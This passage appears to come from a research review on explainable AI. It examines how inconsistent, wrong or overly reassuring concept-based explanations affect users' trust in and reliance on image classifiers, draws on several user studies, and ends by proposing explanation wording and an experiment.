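Experience with other heatmaps encourages users to read bright areas on a concept map as important. The most common explanation in medical imaging is the saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the output responds to it. Brightness on a concept map only means that the concept is present, so a bright map for "brown fur" with a score near zero looks broken to someone used to saliency maps. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that saliency maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on.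 A concept's name is supposed to provide that missing information, but concepts extracted without labels often come with example pictures instead of a name, and participants in the HU-MCD study often couldn't tell such concepts apart.

Clear names may prevent the confusion. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed radiologists a network's ratings of lung nodules on several properties. One nodule got 3 out of 5 for roundness, 4 for a sharp margin, 5 for solid texture and 2 for spikes at its edge. All four ratings describe the same small patch of the scan, but a radiologist would be unlikely to see a conflict between them. These ratings measure how much of each property the nodule has, not how important the property is to the network's prediction. Still, users who read the names "ears" and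 "fur" before looking at the heatmaps could likewise see no conflict between different importance scores.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

A questionnaire measures reported trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a system changes what people do. Neither shows whether the system deserves it. Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

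Suppose a sonographer judges from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 20 weeks old, then sees a model's estimate of 24 weeks and settles on 23. The sonographer has moved three of the four weeks towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person moves towards a model's estimate that was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or doesn't move towards one that was further away. If the fetus is really 25 weeks old, the sonographer was right to move. If it is 21 weeks old, moving was over-reliance, because the first estimate was off by one week and the model's by three.

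A user may trust the label "beagle", trust that the network had good reasons for it, or trust that the explanation describes those reasons correctly. Conflicting scores could reduce any one of these kinds of trust without affecting the other two.

### When explanations are inconsistent

The most dramatic loss of trust comes from a small experiment with 17 undergraduates. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, told them that a 3 by 3 grid of black and white pixels counts as positive if both top corners are white. The students then watched three sessions of a machine learning this rule. The images, predictions and corrections were the same each time, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the explanations highlighted the two most relevant pixels and settled on the top corners from the fourth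 round. In the third, they never did. These are the shares of students who answered yes after each session:

| Question | No explanations | Explanations settle on the right pixels | Explanations never settle on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

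The number of students who believed the machine had learned the rule rose from six to eleven and then fell to two, although its predictions never changed. If the explanations were accurate, the students were right to lose trust, since a machine that uses the wrong pixels hasn't learned the rule. Each student saw all three sessions, so the good explanations in the second may have made those in the third look worse.

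The students knew the correct rule and could see that the highlighted pixels didn't fit it. In the beagle example, both heatmaps cover a sensible part of the picture, and the user doesn't know which score is right. The experiment shows that explanations can reduce trust in a model even when its predictions stay the same, but it provides little evidence about whether a gap between two scores would do so.

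Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, studied inconsistency more directly by interviewing 15 learning scientists. They imagined teaching a large course with advice from either two human teaching assistants or two computer models. The models had the same architecture and were both 96.65% accurate. For the first student, the two advisers made the same prediction for slightly different reasons. For the second, they made the same prediction for completely different reasons, and for the third, both their predictions and their reasons differed.

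Trust in the models fell as the disagreement grew, while trust in the assistants stayed level. One participant would allow people a larger margin of error but expected models to be coherent. All 15 participants found it believable that two assistants could agree on a student for different reasons, but three couldn't imagine this of two models with the same architecture.

Swamy's own experiments show that those three were mistaken. Five models of student success that differed only in their random seed were almost equally accurate, at about 98%. Yet the time students spent on videos in week ten had an importance score of 0.34 in one model and zero in another. Some of the distrust in the interviews may therefore have come from overestimating how consistent neural networks are.

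The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. The assistants apparently always came before the models, and the disagreements grew from one student to the next, so the order may have contributed to the decline. The interviews also concern two models, whereas the beagle's scores come from one. Users might lose more trust when a single network's scores seem to conflict, or they might see no conflict because the scores have different names.

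### The disagreement problem

Researchers call it the disagreement problem when different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *XALIGN* (2026) cites interviews by Krishna and colleagues in which data scientists said they often met such conflicts at work but had no streamlined way to make sense of them. Overlapping concepts are a related case, where the apparent conflict is between scores from a single method.

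In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will get worse and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. For one patient, the top factor from one explanation method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the factors from the other method did. For another patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

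The clinicians weren't much concerned, as long as the alert was correct. Six of them said they valued accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said different explanations could lead to the same decision. But twelve said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own reasoning, and three warned that ambiguous factors cause confusion.

In both the second patient's case and the beagle's, the dispute is about importance, not what is present. However, the patient's case involves one factor with two ranks, while the beagle's involves two concepts with one score each. Rahman and colleagues also chose only cases with correct alerts, and they recorded opinions without measuring how trust or decisions changed.

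The learning scientists minded inconsistent reasons and the clinicians mostly didn't, plausibly because the two groups needed the reasons for different purposes. The learning scientists had to choose which of the listed behaviours to address with a student, so a wrong reason would have led to the wrong help. A clinician who gets an alert examines the patient whatever the listed factors are. If this is right, conflicting scores should bother a developer who has to decide what to fix in the network much more than a user who only wants to know the dog's breed.

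### When explanations are wrong

Other experiments kept the predictions fixed and made the explanations worse. They are relevant to conflicting scores because a difference between scores that comes from the explanation method is a kind of wrong explanation.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports a study in which 286 people judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. It highlighted four words that drove its decision, highlighted four random words, or gave no explanation. Each participant saw only one of the nine combinations of accuracy and explanation. The last column below shows how often people changed a correct answer to match the classifier's wrong one, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

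| Accuracy | Explanation | Reported trust | Followed the classifier into an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |

For the 3% classifier, reported trust was about 2 whatever the explanation. With the other two classifiers, people reported less trust when they saw random words than when they saw no explanation. Random words reduced reported trust more than faithful ones only with the 76% classifier, perhaps because its frequent mistakes made people pay more attention to its explanations. People said they trusted the 97% classifier less with faithful explanations than with none, but they followed its errors six times as often. That ratio is uncertain because the classifier was so accurate that each participant had about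 one chance to follow an error. Papenmeier and colleagues also call their measure of behaviour ambiguous.

A false concept score is harder to notice than a randomly highlighted word. If an explanation highlights "the" and "on" in an offensive tweet, anyone can see that something is wrong. A user who sees a score of 0.05 for "brown fur" has no similar clue that it should be 0.5. The drop in trust caused by random words is therefore probably a poor guide to how false scores affect trust, unless a second score on the same region makes the user suspicious.

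Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Some guessed alone, while others also saw the estimate of a fairly accurate network. Some of the groups that saw the estimate also got a saliency map, which came from the same network, from a network trained to use the background as a shortcut, or from a random generator that highlighted a patch away from the face.

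Seeing the network's estimate reduced people's average error from 10.0 to 8.4 years. Adding a map to the estimate didn't change the error significantly. It was 8.0 years with the real maps, 8.5 with the shortcut maps and 8.7 with the random maps. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust either. Chu and colleagues defined trust as the distance between a person's guess and the network's, so it measures reliance. People rated even the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. One participant noticed that the network did badly at finding faces, but said "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

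This result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the confidence interval for the random maps extends to an increase of 1.48 years in the distance between the two guesses, about 40% of the usual distance. Still, if people largely ignore a heatmap that highlights the wall behind someone's head, two different scores for the same dog's head seem unlikely to change their behaviour much. But the participants saw only one map per face and no scores, so they had nothing to compare.

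The sonographer study by Nicolson and colleagues also found little average effect. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages: alone, with a model's estimate, and with an estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and similar parts of training images.

| Measure | Estimate only | Estimate and explanation |
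|---|---|---|
| Average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, though with ten people only a large effect could have reached significance. Individual responses also varied widely. After seeing explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. One clinician complained that the heatmaps and boxes often had nothing to do with the test image.

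Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust fell for some clinicians because the explanations didn't match how they estimate age by eye. Similarly, in the beagle example, a user who recognises the breed by coat colour may distrust the network because "brown fur" scored near zero, even if no other concept highlighted the head. An experiment on conflicting scores would have to separate the effect of such a mismatch from the effect of the conflict.

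### When explanations make people trust too much

Explanations can also increase users' trust in a network when it is wrong. In the lung nodule study, six radiologists each judged 36 nodules as benign or malignant with the help of a network that was wrong in half of the cases. For a third of the nodules they saw only the prediction, for another third they also saw ratings of properties such as roundness, and for the rest they saw typical example images as well. The radiologists were fairly confident in the network when it was right, regardless of the explanation, but when it was wrong their confidence tended to rise with the amount of explanation. With the fullest explanations, they also diagnosed more accurately when the network was right and less accurately when it was wrong.

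The evidence is thin, because each version covered only six wrong predictions and the nodules differed between versions. The radiologists also had to work from a single flat image instead of their usual three-dimensional scans, which may have made them easier to influence. Even so, Gallée and colleagues tested something close to a concept-based explanation, and neat scores with sensible names made wrong predictions more convincing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, is consistent with this result. It counts 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence, but three of these also reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

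An odd-looking pair of scores might therefore help by making users stop and think. Rahman and colleagues observed something like this when clinicians used the discrepancies to scrutinise the tool's output without rejecting it. The interviews couldn't show whether this kind of doubt helps people catch wrong predictions.

### Should a gap between scores lower trust?

Trust in the prediction should hardly change. A gap is evidence against the label "beagle" only if gaps are more common when the network is wrong. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time, and explanations contain a large gap in 60% of correct cases and 80% of wrong ones. After seeing a gap, the chance that the label is right is

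(0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 93%

These rates are invented, but they show that gaps would have to be far more common in wrong predictions than in correct ones to change the chance of a correct prediction much. If they are equally common in both, the chance stays at 95%.

Users' trust in the network's reasons should depend on which concept has the high score. Relying on the floppy ears and not the fur is a sensible way to recognise a beagle. But a high score for a camera's timestamp printed across the dog's head should worry users, and would be just as worrying if the timestamp were the only concept shown.

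A gap between scores can reasonably cast doubt on the explanation. If two concept vectors are nearly identical but have very different scores, the method may have divided one pattern arbitrarily, and users have no good reason to believe either score until someone has checked for artefacts.

The case for showing users the gap between scores is strongest when the highlighted region looks right but the network uses it for the wrong reason. On the lymph node slides with the contrast shortcut, for example, a heatmap over the tissue would reassure a pathologist. Only separate scores for contrast and tissue structure could reveal the problem, and merging or averaging them would hide it. The pathologist would then be falsely reassured about every slide on which the network used the shortcut.

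But displaying an artefact can also do harm, because it invites doubt about a network that may be working well. The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates, so abandoning the model over a meaningless gap between scores would have raised their error by about a week. Duplicate concepts also make an explanation longer and more repetitive. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), an experiment with 100 participants found that longer explanations and repeated variables slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

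Both arguments are reasons to check a gap before showing it to the user. Developers should see every gap, including the unexplained ones, because finding the causes is part of their job. *XALIGN* similarly treats disagreement between methods as a source of insight into a model. Someone who only wants to understand one prediction needs to see the gaps that passed the checks, and a combined score for two concepts where the division between them is arbitrary. This won't maximise trust, but that shouldn't be the aim. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review which argues that clinicians' trust should be appropriate, not as high as possible.

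An error in the scores can do more harm to people who can't judge the prediction themselves. A dog breeder can ignore a strange explanation and look at the dog, but somebody who has never seen a beagle has to use the explanation as evidence. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a user study with language models, participants who couldn't solve a problem did much better with an explanation than with only the answer.

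### Wording the explanation of the dog's head

In the two-channel example, software would typically show two identical heatmaps beside removal scores of 1.5 for "floppy ears" and 0.05 for "brown fur", and leave the user to work out why the scores differ when the heatmaps match. A few sentences of explanation can remove the apparent contradiction, but what the analyst can truthfully write depends on what they have found out.

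| What the analyst knows | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The gap survived the checks | "Two patterns occur on the dog's head. Without the floppy ears pattern, the beagle score drops from 1.55 to 0.05. Without the brown fur pattern, it only drops to 1.50. The colours show where a pattern occurs, not how much it matters." |
| The total is stable but the division isn't | "Patterns on the dog's head account for the whole beagle score of 1.55. We can't reliably divide this between the ears and the fur." |
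| Nobody has run the checks | "Floppy ears scored higher than brown fur in this analysis. The difference may change if we repeat it." |

The first version works because it makes clear that the scores and the heatmaps describe different things. It also uses the word "pattern", because the analyst chose the name "floppy ears" and the vector may include other features. It doesn't claim that the network would ignore the fur in other photographs, because the analyst would have to test that on dogs with a different coat.

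Drawing contribution maps on a colour scale shared by all concepts could also help. The map for "brown fur" would then be almost blank, while the map for "floppy ears" would be bright. Brightness would indicate importance, as it does on the saliency maps that users may already know. The software could still offer the ordinary concept map to show where the fur is.

Good wording could make an artefact as believable as a real difference. The first version in the table would read equally well if the factorisation had divided one pattern arbitrarily, and the radiologists' reactions suggest that a fuller explanation can increase confidence in a wrong answer. Researchers could test this with the FunnyBirds cartoons, where they decide which part of the bird determines its class. Half of the participants would see a real gap between the scores of two concepts on the same part, and half would see an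 artificial one. Within each half, some would get only the numbers and others the worded explanation. The researchers could ask participants how far they trust the network and what it would predict if one feature changed. They could also include some wrong predictions to see who follows them. Helpful wording should lead to more correct answers about the real gap. If it also raises trust in the artificial gap, it is only making the explanation more persuasive.
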